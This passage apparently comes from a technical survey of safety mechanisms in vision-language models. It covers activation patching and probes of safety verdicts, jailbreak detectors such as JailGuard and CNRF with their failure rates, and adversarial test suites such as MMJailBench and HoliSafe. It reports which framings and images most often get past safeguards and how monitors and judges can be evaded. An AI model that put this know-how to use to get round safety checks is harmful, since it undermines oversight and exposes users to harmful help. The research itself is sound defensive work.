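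The researchers told three open models to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it was not. They patched the changed word or image region, the last token of the prompt and some positions in between, at every layer. The full text experiment patches each position at each layer in both directions and at four strengths, so a model with 64 layers and a pair with 20 positions to test requires 10,240 runs.

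In the early layers, copying the state of the changed word shifted the verdict almost completely, and copying the changed image region shifted it substantially. These effects faded to about zero in the later layers, where copying the last token's state shifted the verdict instead. The researchers call the first layer where copying the last token's state gives an average recovery above 0.5 the handoff layer. It was between 54% and 70% of the way through each model. On image pairs, recovery in Gemma 3 rose from 0.39 to 0.90 in a single layer, though some of that sharpness may come from measuring probabilities.

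| Model | Pairs | Pairs patched | Handoff layer | AUROC, model's own verdict | AUROC, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64 layers) | Text | 36 of 57 | 45 | 0.997 | 0.94 |
| | Image | 25 of 60 | 44 | 0.979 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3-8B (28 layers) | Text | 32 of 57 | 19 | 0.982 | 0.92 |
| | Image | 15 of 60 | 18 | 0.940 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) | Text | 26 of 57 | 26 | 1.000 | 0.84 |
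| | Image | 25 of 60 | 26 | 0.995 | 0.78 |

The researchers also averaged the difference between the last token's safe and unsafe states over all the other pairs, then added this average to the last token's state in the pair under test. This changed the verdict in about the same layers as patching did. The last token's state therefore has a component that roughly represents "safe" or "unsafe" across situations as different as fires and railings.

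Testers who patch only the last token can wrongly conclude that a layer doesn't matter. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed models objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. They then copied in states from a run with an ordinary yellow banana. Copying the states at all positions switched the answer to the usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases, but copying only the last token's state did so in at most 1%. Almost all of the effect came from the image positions. The researchers patched only one layer per model, so they may have chosen layers before the image information reached the last token. Most of their models also date from 2024 or earlier.

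### The model's verdict and the correct one

The last two columns of the table show how well a simple probe on the last token's state predicts the correct label and the model's own verdict. The probe uses the same average difference between safe and unsafe states, calculated without the pair under test. Although the researchers built the probe from the correct labels, it was better at predicting the model's verdict.

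This happens because the models were often wrong. InternVL3 judged both versions correctly in only 15 of the 60 image pairs, which is no better than guessing. When a model misjudges a case, its last state mostly reflects the mistaken verdict, and a probe that reads this state repeats the mistake. Such a probe can reveal the verdict early, but it is a poor independent check on whether the verdict is correct. The experiment did not test other positions or layers, where a correct judgement might still be readable.

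The probe could also detect the verdict before the last token had much influence. In Gemma 3, its AUROC for the image pairs passed 0.9 at layer 20, six layers before the handoff. Presumably the last token was still receiving information from the image in those six layers, so evidence from the original image could override a patch.

### What patching leaves uncertain

The patching results cover only pairs the models judged correctly, because the recovery formula needs a safe version that scores higher than the unsafe one. The results therefore show how the models reach correct verdicts but don't explain the wrong ones, which matter more for safety. The probe results include every pair, so they don't have this limitation.

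The image pairs are also less controlled than the text pairs. Only 14 of the 60 are identical outside the intended region, because the image-editing software altered other pixels in the remaining 46. The vision encoder can also spread information from one part of an image to another. The effect of patching a region is therefore not exactly the effect of the intended change. The text and image pairs used different instructions and image sources, so small differences between their handoff layers mean little.

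More generally, patching can put a model into a state that no real input would produce, and the output may then change through a pathway that the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such states with a wide range of methods. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this risk by giving four text models extra pathways, which stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. They then used a method that searches for the most effective change to a state. On one task, when the planted pathways were of the more easily detectable kinds, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on them. Measuring how far a changed state lay from natural ones did not reliably expose these false successes.

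In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of the problem. In one deliberately restricted test of Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. SSU-Bench copies real states from closely matched inputs instead of searching for effective changes. This should reduce the risk but doesn't remove it.

### The interaction residual

Park and colleagues (October 2026) argue that developers should report more than whether a system classifies harmful inputs correctly. They propose a "controllability profile" with four parts:

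- **Detectability:** whether a probe can read the safety signal from the internal states.
- **Cross-modal specificity:** whether the signal depends on the image and the text together.
- **Intervention sensitivity:** whether editing the signal changes the verdict or the output.
- **Selectivity:** whether the edit leaves harmless cases alone.

To measure the second part, they try to remove whatever the image and the text contribute separately. They run the model on both inputs, on the image alone and on the text alone, and calculate

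$$r = h(\text{both}) - h(\text{image}) - h(\text{text}) + \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{benign}}$ is the average state for harmless combinations. If the two inputs made separate contributions that simply added up, the subtraction would cancel both. What remained would be the same for every case and useless to a probe. Any useful information in $r$ should therefore come from the interaction. This is a stricter aim than that of the four-way control, which a probe can pass by adding an image score to a text score.

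The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained on the residual. Both kinds had to sort cases into harmless, openly toxic and implicitly toxic (toxic only when the inputs are combined). The specificity rate is higher when a probe's score depends on having both inputs, but Park and colleagues give no formula for the rate.

| Model | Probe | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, unseen groups | Cross-modal specificity |
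|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Ordinary | 91.3% | 33.4% | 12.5% |
| LlavaGuard | Residual | 98.3% | 98.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.2% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Residual | 63.0% | 64.2% | 21.0% |

On LlavaGuard, the ordinary probe looked accurate at first, but its accuracy fell to about chance for three classes when the researchers kept whole groups of cases out of the training data. The residual probe did as well as before. On Qwen3.5, the ordinary probe relied on the text and remained accurate on new groups, while the residual probe was more specific to the combination but much less accurate.

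The residual may not cleanly isolate the interaction, because Park and colleagues average the states over all positions. If an image supplies 98% of the positions, the text contributes only 2% of the average for the combined input but all of the average for the text alone. Subtracting the text-only average from the combined average leaves most of the text's contribution in the residual, with its sign reversed, so a probe trained on the residual might still learn a text shortcut. Summing the states, or comparing them at matched positions, would avoid this problem.

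### Editing the signal without harming other cases

For the other two parts of the profile, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs activates 128 of its 16,384 features at a time. They trained a classifier on these features and set the ones most associated with the interaction to zero. Before any edit, the classifier gave implicitly toxic cases an average 87.3% probability of being implicitly toxic on LlavaGuard and 88.7% on Qwen3.5.

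| Features set to zero | LlavaGuard, toxic cases scored as implicitly toxic | LlavaGuard, harmless cases scored as harmless | Qwen3.5, toxic cases scored as implicitly toxic | Qwen3.5, harmless cases scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 91.9% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 12.3% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 5.6% |

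In LlavaGuard, removing four to eight features eliminated the toxic signal and didn't affect harmless cases, but removing one or sixteen made the classifier label every harmless case openly toxic. Qwen3.5 had no usable range, because small edits didn't weaken the signal and larger ones disrupted the harmless cases. Editing Qwen3.5 along a single direction, the difference between the two groups' average states, suppressed the signal, but harmless cases then had only a 3.7% probability of being classified as harmless.

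These results overstate how much control the edits give, because the classifier uses the same features that the researchers removed. A better test is whether the model's responses improve. Park and colleagues applied a related edit while LlavaGuard answered 200 joint-risk requests from HoliSafe. The share of unsafe responses fell from 95.5% to 92.0% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Responses to 200 harmless requests did not get worse, so the edit was selective, but it reduced unsafe responses only slightly. LlavaGuard is designed to classify images rather than answer users, which probably explains the very high starting rates. Qwen3.5 is a general model, so the contrast between the two can't be attributed to any one difference.

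### Why a readable signal may not be controllable

A probe can still be useful for monitoring if editing the model's states along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's output, because monitoring requires only a readable signal. The lack of effect does matter to a developer who wants to correct a harmful response by editing those states, or who treats the probe's accuracy as evidence of how the model makes decisions.

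One reason for the difference is that a probe can improve its accuracy by cancelling noise. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is higher for harmful requests but also contains noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. But harmful and harmless requests differ on average only in the first number, so pushing the state along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with harm. In general, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the average states of the two groups and $\Sigma$ for the covariance within them, the directions are

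$$w_{\text{probe}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0), \qquad w_{\text{mean}} \propto \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The first is the best linear probe under standard assumptions. The second, the difference in means, is a common choice for steering, or adding a direction to a model's state to change its behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between the two on text, using three models that included Qwen3.5-9B. They adjusted the strengths so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For positive or negative sentiment, it worked about as well. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used the difference in means both to read verdicts and to change them, which may be why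 one direction worked for both.

A model can also contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. In the experiment with oddly coloured objects, probes could read the colour in the image from an early layer equally well whether the model gave that colour or the usual one. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B, a text model from 2024. A probe perfectly separated questions about real places and other things from questions about invented ones (AUROC 1.000). But steering along the difference in average states made the model fabricate more answers, so choosing that direction doesn't guarantee control either.

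Control can also fail because a signal is spread too widely for an edit in one place to affect it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for individual neurons responsible for refusals in ten vision-language models. For harmful text they found 88 per model on average, and disabling these reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. For harmful images they found at most nine, and disabling them had no consistent effect. Five directions captured the safety signal from text, while capturing the signal from images took at least 50.

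A probe's accuracy also does not reliably indicate which layer to edit. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested the speech recogniser Whisper and found almost no correlation (0.004) across layers between how accurately probes identified the speaker's gender and how much steering helped. In a test of speaker age on HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64. Developers can use probes to suggest layers to try, but they have to test the edits.

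## Counterfactual comparison as a live monitor

A monitor on live traffic receives one request at a time, without a label or matched partner, but it can still make counterfactual comparisons in two ways. It can alter the request several times and check whether the model's answers change, or it can compare the request with a stored bank of matched harmless and harmful cases.

### Altering the input and comparing the answers

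Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording or on pixel values that an attacker has tuned, so a small change to the input often breaks them. An ordinary request usually gets much the same answer after such a change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, built a detector on this difference. For a request with an image, it works in five steps:

1. Make eight altered copies of the input. By default, the changes to the image are rotation, blurring and a reduction in the number of colours.
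2. Run the protected model on each copy, and turn each answer into a vector.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every two answers. Rescale each answer's list of similarities so that it adds up to 1, and call the result $Q_i$.
4. Compare these lists using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_k Q_i(k) \log \frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

5. Flag the request if any $D_{ij}$ reaches a threshold, which is 0.025 for images. Also flag it if all the answers are refusals, since eight refusals resemble each other and would otherwise pass.

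On MiniGPT-4, a model from 2023, JailGuard caught 88% of image attacks with a precision of 74%. Together with the reported accuracy of 83%, this implies that it flagged about 21% of harmless inputs. Using more copies catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. JailGuard caught 60% of image attacks with two copies and 100% with 32, but accuracy was usually best with 6 to 14. Open-ended requests are a particular problem because the model may give completely different answers each time, for example when a user asks for names for a group chat.

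Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper check called CIDER, which doesn't need the model's answers. It targets images whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make the model comply with a harmful request. This optimisation tends to move the image's representation closer to that of the request, and removing noise from the image partly reverses the effect. CIDER therefore denoises the image in stages and flags it if its similarity to the text falls by more than a threshold $\tau$ at any stage:

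$$\cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{image}}) - \cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{denoised}}) > \tau$$

The vectors $E$ come from the encoders of a separate model, so CIDER can protect a model whose internals are inaccessible. It caught about 80% of the attacks and added 1.02 seconds per request. But the protected models' scores on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, fell by about 30%. The researchers had set the threshold so that 95% of clean images paired with harmful questions would pass, and that pass rate evidently didn't hold for ordinary questions.

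### Later results and the cost of extra passes

JailGuard has done worse in later tests. Hua and colleagues, who developed the contrastive scoring method, measured 86% recall and a 35% false-positive rate on LLaVA-1.6. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recall was 64%, the false-positive rate was 52%, and the AUROC was 0.44, worse than chance. They found that some attacks succeeded on every altered copy, so the answers agreed and the detector missed them. Rotating a photograph also changed the model's answers to some harmless questions, which caused false alarms. Azov and colleagues found that JailGuard, at its default thresholds, missed 61% of image jailbreaks and 44% of image-based prompt injections, and had a 13% false-positive rate on images.

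Results also depend on how well the protected model already refuses attacks, because a model that rarely refuses will answer most of the altered copies in the same harmful way. When Xu and colleagues ran JailGuard on five models, all from before 2025, the share of attacks it detected ranged from 32% on InstructBLIP to 94% on GPT-4V.

Neither method is well suited to joint risk. If a model explains how to serve the spoiled food, it will probably do so whether or not the photograph is slightly blurred, and all eight answers will agree. CIDER wouldn't help either, because nobody has tampered with the photograph.

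JailGuard also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write eight answers before the user gets one. Xu and colleagues found that it took eight to nine times the normal processing time, and Azov and colleagues measured a median of 12.9 seconds per input. An operator can run the copies in parallel to shorten the wait, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. On MiniGPT-4, eight copies needed about 25% more memory.

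Making the comparison only when something already looks wrong reduces the computation needed. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence for models that control robots, runs a lightweight detector on every camera frame and makes counterfactual checks only on flagged frames. Targeted changes can also be more informative than random ones. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an AI agent's step in three ways, with the user's request masked, with the material from outside tools cleaned, or with both changes. If the agent takes the same suspicious action without the user's request but stops once the material is clean, the instruction to take that action probably came from the material.

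### Comparing the input with stored pairs

A monitor can avoid altering each request by preparing the counterfactuals in advance. In *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their version of this method, CNRF, on the open 2025 models Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and InternVL3-8B.

To build the bank, the researchers have Gemma 3 12B rewrite each harmful request in a set as a harmless one. The rewrite keeps the topic, the names, the approximate length and how much the request depends on its image. It changes the user's intent, for example from carrying out an attack to preventing one, or from evading a rule to complying with it. The researchers discard a pair if the rewrite is still harmful or its wording differs too much from the original. They also present the same request in several forms, such as plain text, a document or writing in a picture, so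 that differences in format are easier to separate from differences in intent.

The protected model then processes both halves of each pair. On Qwen2.5-VL it does so with a fixed safety prompt, and on InternVL3 both with and without one. CNRF takes internal states from several depths and compresses them to eight numbers for Qwen2.5-VL or four for InternVL3. Write $b$ for the harmless half of a pair and $q$ for the harmful half. The pair's midpoint and direction are

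$$m = \frac{b + q}{2}, \qquad a = q - b$$

and a new request with the compressed state $z$ gets the score

$$c(z) = \frac{2\,(z - m) \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The harmless half scores −1, the harmful half +1 and the midpoint 0. Suppose, for example, that each state has only two numbers, and that a pair has its harmless half at (0, 0) and its harmful half at (2, 0). The midpoint $m$ is (1, 0) and the direction $a$ is (2, 0). For a request at $z = (1.5, 1)$, the difference $z - m$ is (0.5, 1), and its product with $a$ is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 1$. The score is $2 \times 1 / 4 = 0.5$, so the request is halfway from the midpoint to the harmful half along $a$.

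### Nearby pairs and unfamiliar requests

A single pair may be a poor guide, so CNRF uses the pairs whose midpoints are nearest to the request, 16 for Qwen2.5-VL and 4 for InternVL3. Each has to come from a different original task, so that several versions of one task can't dominate. For Qwen2.5-VL, the combined score before rescaling is

$$r_0(z) = \frac{2\sum_i \beta_i\,(z - m_i)\cdot a_i}{\sum_i \lVert a_i \rVert^2}$$

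where $\beta_i$ is a weight learned from labelled examples. If every weight is 1 and all the directions are equally long, this is simply the average of the separate scores. Suppose that the example has a second pair, with its harmless half at (1, 1) and its harmful half at (1, 3). The request at (1.5, 1) scores −1 on that pair, and the average of 0.5 and −1 is −0.25. Adding one pair has moved the request to the harmless side, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are in the bank. CNRF finally rescales $r_0$ using the scores of harmless examples to get the risk score $r$.

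The first score doesn't show how far a request is from the bank. A request at (1.5, 10) would also score 0.5 on the first pair, although it is far from both halves. CNRF therefore measures the request's distance from the stored harmless examples and rescales it to give a second score, $s$. A high $s$ means that the bank covers the request poorly, not that the request is harmful. Earlier detectors confused unfamiliar inputs with harmful ones, and keeping the two scores separate is meant to avoid this.

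The separation isn't complete in practice. On Qwen2.5-VL, the decision to review a request normally depends on $r$ alone, and $s$ is only a diagnostic. On InternVL3 it depends on

$$\min\{\max(r, s),\ r + 1\}$$

with a threshold of about 1.05. Being unfamiliar can therefore raise a request's priority by at most 1. But $r$ is zero for the median harmless example, so a very unfamiliar request goes to review if its risk is only 0.05 above that median. This caused few false alarms on two ordinary visual tests, where InternVL3 answered at least 96% of the questions without a review.

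Gemma 3 doesn't use the stored pairs for screening. Its screening signal resembles HiddenDetect's, but weighs words associated with harmful requests against words associated with harmless ones. Removing the pair-based score did not change any of Gemma 3's 3,159 screening decisions.

### Reviewing the draft answer

When a request is flagged, the protected model still writes a draft answer, and CNRF checks whether the draft is acceptable. If it is, the user receives it unchanged. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer from a restricted instruction based on the harmless alternative in a stored pair. For requests with images, the model writes the new answer without access to the original request or the image, so neither can influence it.

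In one case, a user asked how to organise the birthday party shown in a photograph, which had a toy gun beside the cake. CNRF flagged the request, but the draft contained only ordinary party advice, so the user received it.

The review made a modest difference on InternVL3. Refusing every flagged request cut the attack success rate from 29.9% to 10.0%, but the model then refused 34.0% of harmless requests that look risky. The review lowered that refusal rate to 29.7%, with attack success at 10.7%. On Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, the full review did no better on these measures than a simpler version that always replaced the draft. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-VL, an additional check by the same model let through answers to 12 more of the 48 harmless requests without raising attack success, but the pilot had only 130 inputs.

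The overhead is mostly far lower than JailGuard's. On 32 harmless requests, the average time per answer rose from 1.59 to 1.87 seconds on Qwen2.5-VL, from 3.27 to 3.59 on Gemma 3, and from 1.20 to 1.75 on InternVL3.

### Defence success and harmless requests

Wang and colleagues tested CNRF on five families of multimodal jailbreaks, including their own MMJailBench. Defence success is the share of attacks that don't obtain usable harmful help, averaged over the five families. Non-refusal is the share of 300 harmless but risky-looking requests from MOSSBench that the model neither fully nor partly refuses.

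| Model | Defence success, undefended | Defence success, CNRF | Non-refusal, undefended | Non-refusal, CNRF | MM-Vet, undefended | MM-Vet, CNRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.6% | 88.57% | 72.00% | 58.67% | 68.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.1% | 86.06% | 80.33% | 77.00% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.1% | 89.30% | 76.67% | 70.33% | 78.5% | 75.6% |

The undefended models already resisted more than half of the attacks, and CNRF raised defence success by a further 19 to 33 percentage points. Its side effects were worst on Qwen2.5-VL, which refused 13 points more of the harmless requests. In the same test, CIDER raised defence success by only 3 to 11 points and lowered MM-Vet scores by 12 to 20. OH-Defense, which edits the model's internal processing, had slightly higher defence success than CNRF on InternVL3, at 89.4%, but it reduced the model's MM-Vet score to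 5.8%, making the model almost useless for ordinary questions.

The screening step would still be too imprecise to block requests by itself. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 61% of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, 81% on Gemma 3 and 75% on InternVL3. It outperformed HiddenDetect and contrastive scoring on all three models, though Wang and colleagues had trained the contrastive detectors on CNRF's pairs instead of the data those detectors originally used.

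### Whether the pairs matter

On Qwen2.5-VL, the stored pairs clearly contributed to the result. In a validation set of 770 inputs, the score based on the nearest pairs caught 84% of harmful cases at a 5% false-positive rate. Recall fell to 57% with randomly chosen pairs, and to 55% when the researchers kept each midpoint but gave it the direction of another pair. Choosing nearby pairs mattered less than these drops suggest, because using the whole bank gave 78% recall, and the difference in AUROC between the whole bank and the nearest pairs was within the margin of error.

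On InternVL3, reassigning the directions made no consistent difference. The AUROC was 0.87 with the right directions and 0.86 to 0.89 with the wrong ones. Screening on Gemma 3 does not use the pairs, so only one of the three models provides good evidence that the counterfactual directions help.

Unfamiliarity alone was also a surprisingly good detector on the full validation set. The table compares its AUROC with that of the risk score. The 430 inputs in the second and fourth rows come only from formats that include both harmful and harmless requests.

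| Model and inputs | Risk score from pairs | Unfamiliarity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, all 770 | 0.941 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 430 in shared formats | 0.946 | 0.688 |
| InternVL3, all 770 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| InternVL3, 430 in shared formats | 0.866 | 0.815 |

The full set includes groups of only harmless requests, and many of these probably resemble the stored harmless examples. A detector can do well on such a set by flagging whatever looks new, but in use it would raise false alarms, as JailDAM did.

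### The judge and the bank

Gemma 3 12B generated the harmless halves of the pairs, classified whether attacks had succeeded and whether harmless requests had been refused, and was also one of the protected models. If it misses some kind of harm, the bank may lack good examples of that harm, and the evaluation may count the resulting answers as safe. The study has no human ratings of a sample of answers, which would help to show how serious this problem is.

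The attack success rate also depends on which scores count as a success. The judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counted, although a 3 meant partial help that advanced the harmful goal. Counting 3s as well raises the rate on InternVL3 with CNRF from 10.7% to 15.0%.

An appendix gives a second set of scores, described as coming from the same models, inputs and protocol. Defence success on Qwen2.5-VL is 70.9% without a defence and 94.1% with CNRF in the appendix, compared with 55.6% and 88.6% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference. CNRF helps considerably in both sets, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues also used the evaluation results to choose how many harmless requests the screening could flag, which probably makes the reported balance between safety and refusals somewhat optimistic.

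A bank of pairs can only support the kinds of comparison it contains. CNRF's pairs change the user's request, but a request to serve food is the same whether the food is fresh or spoiled. To cover that kind of joint risk, an operator would need to add pairs that keep the request and change the photograph.

The coverage score can miss such a gap because it measures distance after the states have been compressed to a few numbers. A request that is unusual only in ways the compression discards can look familiar. In the two-dimensional example, a compression that kept only the first number would make the requests at (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 10) identical. An attacker who knew the bank might search for harmful requests that end up close to its harmless examples. The evaluation replayed existing attacks that nobody had adapted to CNRF, so it doesn't show how hard such a search would be.

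## Structured adversarial test suites

Adversarial test suites usually report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the model gives the harmful result. Most suites test a model together with its built-in safeguards, and many can also test guard models.

### The parts of a suite

A tester could turn the spoiled-food example into a small suite in five steps:

1. List the kinds of harm to cover. Food poisoning might come under physical harm, alongside categories such as fraud and privacy.
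2. Choose the factors to vary, such as the state of the food, the wording of the request, and whether the request arrives as typed text or as writing in the picture.
3. Add harmless controls, such as fresh food with a request to serve it. Without them, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.
4. Choose a judge, which is a person or a model that reads each response and scores it.
5. Set the rule for counting a success, including whether partial help is enough.

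*VLSU*, Apple's study of joint risk (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), built its cases in a similar way. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed ideas for images, such as the roof of a tall building, and the researchers retrieved real photographs to match. A model then wrote a request to accompany each photograph, intended to reach a chosen level of risk. Three annotators labelled the image, the text and the combination separately.

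No photograph appears twice in VLSU, so a model can't do well by memorizing images. But this also means researchers can't use the suite to compare two requests about the same photograph.

### Judging the responses

Large suites produce too many responses for people to read, so most testers use a language model as the judge. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the team that developed CNRF, used GPT-5 to score each response and, like the CNRF study, counted only a 4 or 5 out of 5 as a success. The attack success rate based on GPT-5's scores differed from the rate based on human experts' scores by just 0.3 percentage points. But GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it had the lowest attack success rate. The paper reports only overall agreement figures, which don't rule out the possibility that GPT-5 scored its own answers somewhat leniently.

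The choice of judge can greatly affect the measured attack success rate. In *HoliSafe*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had three judges score the same responses. They also scored the responses by counting any without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table shows the resulting rates for two models from 2024.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.5% | 20.8% |
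| GPT-4o | 42.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| Refusal phrases | 40.7% | 41.0% |

Claude looks clearly safer than GPT-4o only when Claude is the judge. Claude may not be favouring itself, because it gave every model in the study lower rates than the other two judges did. The three judges ranked the models very similarly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. A single judge is therefore enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't settle close comparisons, and rates from suites with different judges aren't comparable.

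Judge errors matter most for models that rarely fail. Write $p$ for the true attack success rate, $R$ for the share of harmful responses that the judge recognises, and $F$ for the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. The measured rate is

$$q = pR + (1-p)F$$

If $R$ is 95% and $F$ is 5%, a model with a true rate of 2% has a measured rate of 6.8%. Halving the true rate to 1% lowers the measured rate only to 5.9%. The same judge would be adequate for comparing models with true rates of 30% and 50%.

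A judge's verdict also depends on what it is shown. An instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire looks harmless to a judge that doesn't know the panel carries high voltage. Conversely, a gory picture can be unacceptable even if the request for it was innocent. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore judge each response twice, once alone and once with a short summary of the harmful intent behind the request. A response counts as safe only if it passes both checks. This method agreed with human judgements in 94% of cases.

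### Crossing every factor

In many suites, each case combines one harmful goal, one style of wording and one image. If a model fails, the tester can't tell which of them was responsible. MMJailBench (August 2026) avoids this by crossing four factors, so that every value of each factor appears with every value of the others. It has 272 harmful intents, 6 ways of framing the request, 5 kinds of accompanying image, and 2 carriers (typed text or writing in an image):

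$$272 \times 6 \times 5 \times 2 = 16{,}320$$

Each intent therefore appears in 60 versions, and a tester can compare two framings across the same intents, images and carriers. However, every new factor multiplies the number of test cases. Wang and colleagues tested 16 models and had to judge 261,120 responses. Repeating the test in ten languages would mean judging more than 2.6 million.

The suite also has a light version with 1,500 cases, sampled to keep the same mix. Its attack success rates differed from the full suite's by an average of 0.8 percentage points and by at most 3.5, which is close enough for routine checks of a model's overall rate. But the light version can't reliably locate a weakness in a single combination of harm domain, framing, image and carrier, because there are 540 combinations and it averages fewer than three cases for each.

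### Which factors mattered most

Attack success rates ranged from 2% for GPT-5 to 78% for GLM-4.6V, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9% and Gemini 3 Flash at 31%. The table shows how much the average across all 16 models changed with each factor.

| Factor | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Framing (6) | 23.0%, system role | 64.4%, fictional story |
| Type of harm (18) | 26.7%, unlicensed medical or legal advice | 58.8%, misuse of agents and automation |
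| Carrier (2) | 40.6%, writing in an image | 50.7%, typed text |
| Image (5) | 43.2%, dangerous scene | 47.7%, authorisation document |

Wang and colleagues conclude that framing causes the most variation in attack success. This is reasonable if it means that framing matters more than the general subject of a request, because when the 272 intents are grouped into nine broad domains, attack success has a wider range across framings than across domains in 14 of the 16 models. Attack success varied more between individual intents than between framings in 14 of the 16 models, but the extremes of 272 intents will naturally lie further apart than the extremes of six framings.

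These averages combine very different results for different framings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful help in 91.4% of cases with an academic framing and 0.7% with a system-role framing. InternVL3-8B did so in 88.4% of cases with a story framing and 0.1% with a system-role framing. A suite with only one framing could have made either model look almost perfectly safe or almost defenceless, depending on which framing it used.

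Images relevant to the request raised attack success by 8 to 13 points compared with no image, while blank, noisy or nature images raised it by at most about 2. The effect therefore depends on the picture's content, and pictures that suggest authority had the largest effect. But the authorisation documents and identity credentials came from a different image generator than the other images, so image style may explain some of the difference.

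The lower rate for writing in an image could simply mean that models misread it. To check, Wang and colleagues also calculated the rate after excluding responses that showed a misunderstanding:

$$\text{conditional rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{all cases} - \text{misunderstood cases}}$$

This raised the rate for writing in an image from 40.6% to 42.3%, still well below the 50.9% for typed text. Misreading therefore explains only a small part of the gap. The carrier's effect on the rate also varied by model, with a change of 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

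MMJailBench contains no harmless requests, so it can't show whether a model with a low rate also refuses acceptable ones. Every intent in the suite is harmful in itself, so it shows how images affect a model's response to harmful requests but doesn't test joint risk.

### Crossing safe and unsafe inputs

Lee and colleagues built HoliSafe by crossing safe and unsafe images with safe and unsafe text. This gives five combinations, because a safe image and safe text can be either safe or unsafe together. The test set has 4,031 requests about 1,796 images. The results below are for models from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses. The last row shows how often the models refused harmless requests, and the other rows show attack success rates.

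| Image | Text | Together | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 8.4% | 4.9% | 31.1% |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 15.0% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | 44.0% | 41.1% | 64.9% |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | 46.5% | 28.8% | 79.0% |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

All three models were much better at refusing when the text was unsafe, probably because their safety training relied mostly on text. A suite with only unsafe text would have missed their main weaknesses.

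VLSU adds a third level, "borderline", for material that touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, such as a question about a historical atrocity. Rating the image, the text and their combination on three levels gives $3^3 = 27$ possible patterns, of which 17 occur in practice. Some of the other patterns are excluded by the annotation guidelines, under which a combination that includes a clearly unsafe text can't be rated safe. The suite has 2,186 safe, 3,312 borderline and 2,689 unsafe combinations.

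Models can rank very differently on this mixture than on a suite of only harmful cases. *VLSBench* (2024) pairs harmful images with innocuous text, and was built because models could pass earlier suites after safety training on text alone. Palaskar and colleagues asked models to classify the cases in VLSBench and VLSU as safe or unsafe, counting borderline ones as safe. On VLSBench, Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model from 2024, classified 90.8% of cases correctly, and GPT-5 only 42.4%. On VLSU, Phi-3.5-Vision scored 56.0% and GPT-5 81.6%. A model that called everything unsafe would score 100% on VLSBench and 33% on VLSU, so much of Phi's lead on VLSBench could come from flagging too many cases as unsafe.

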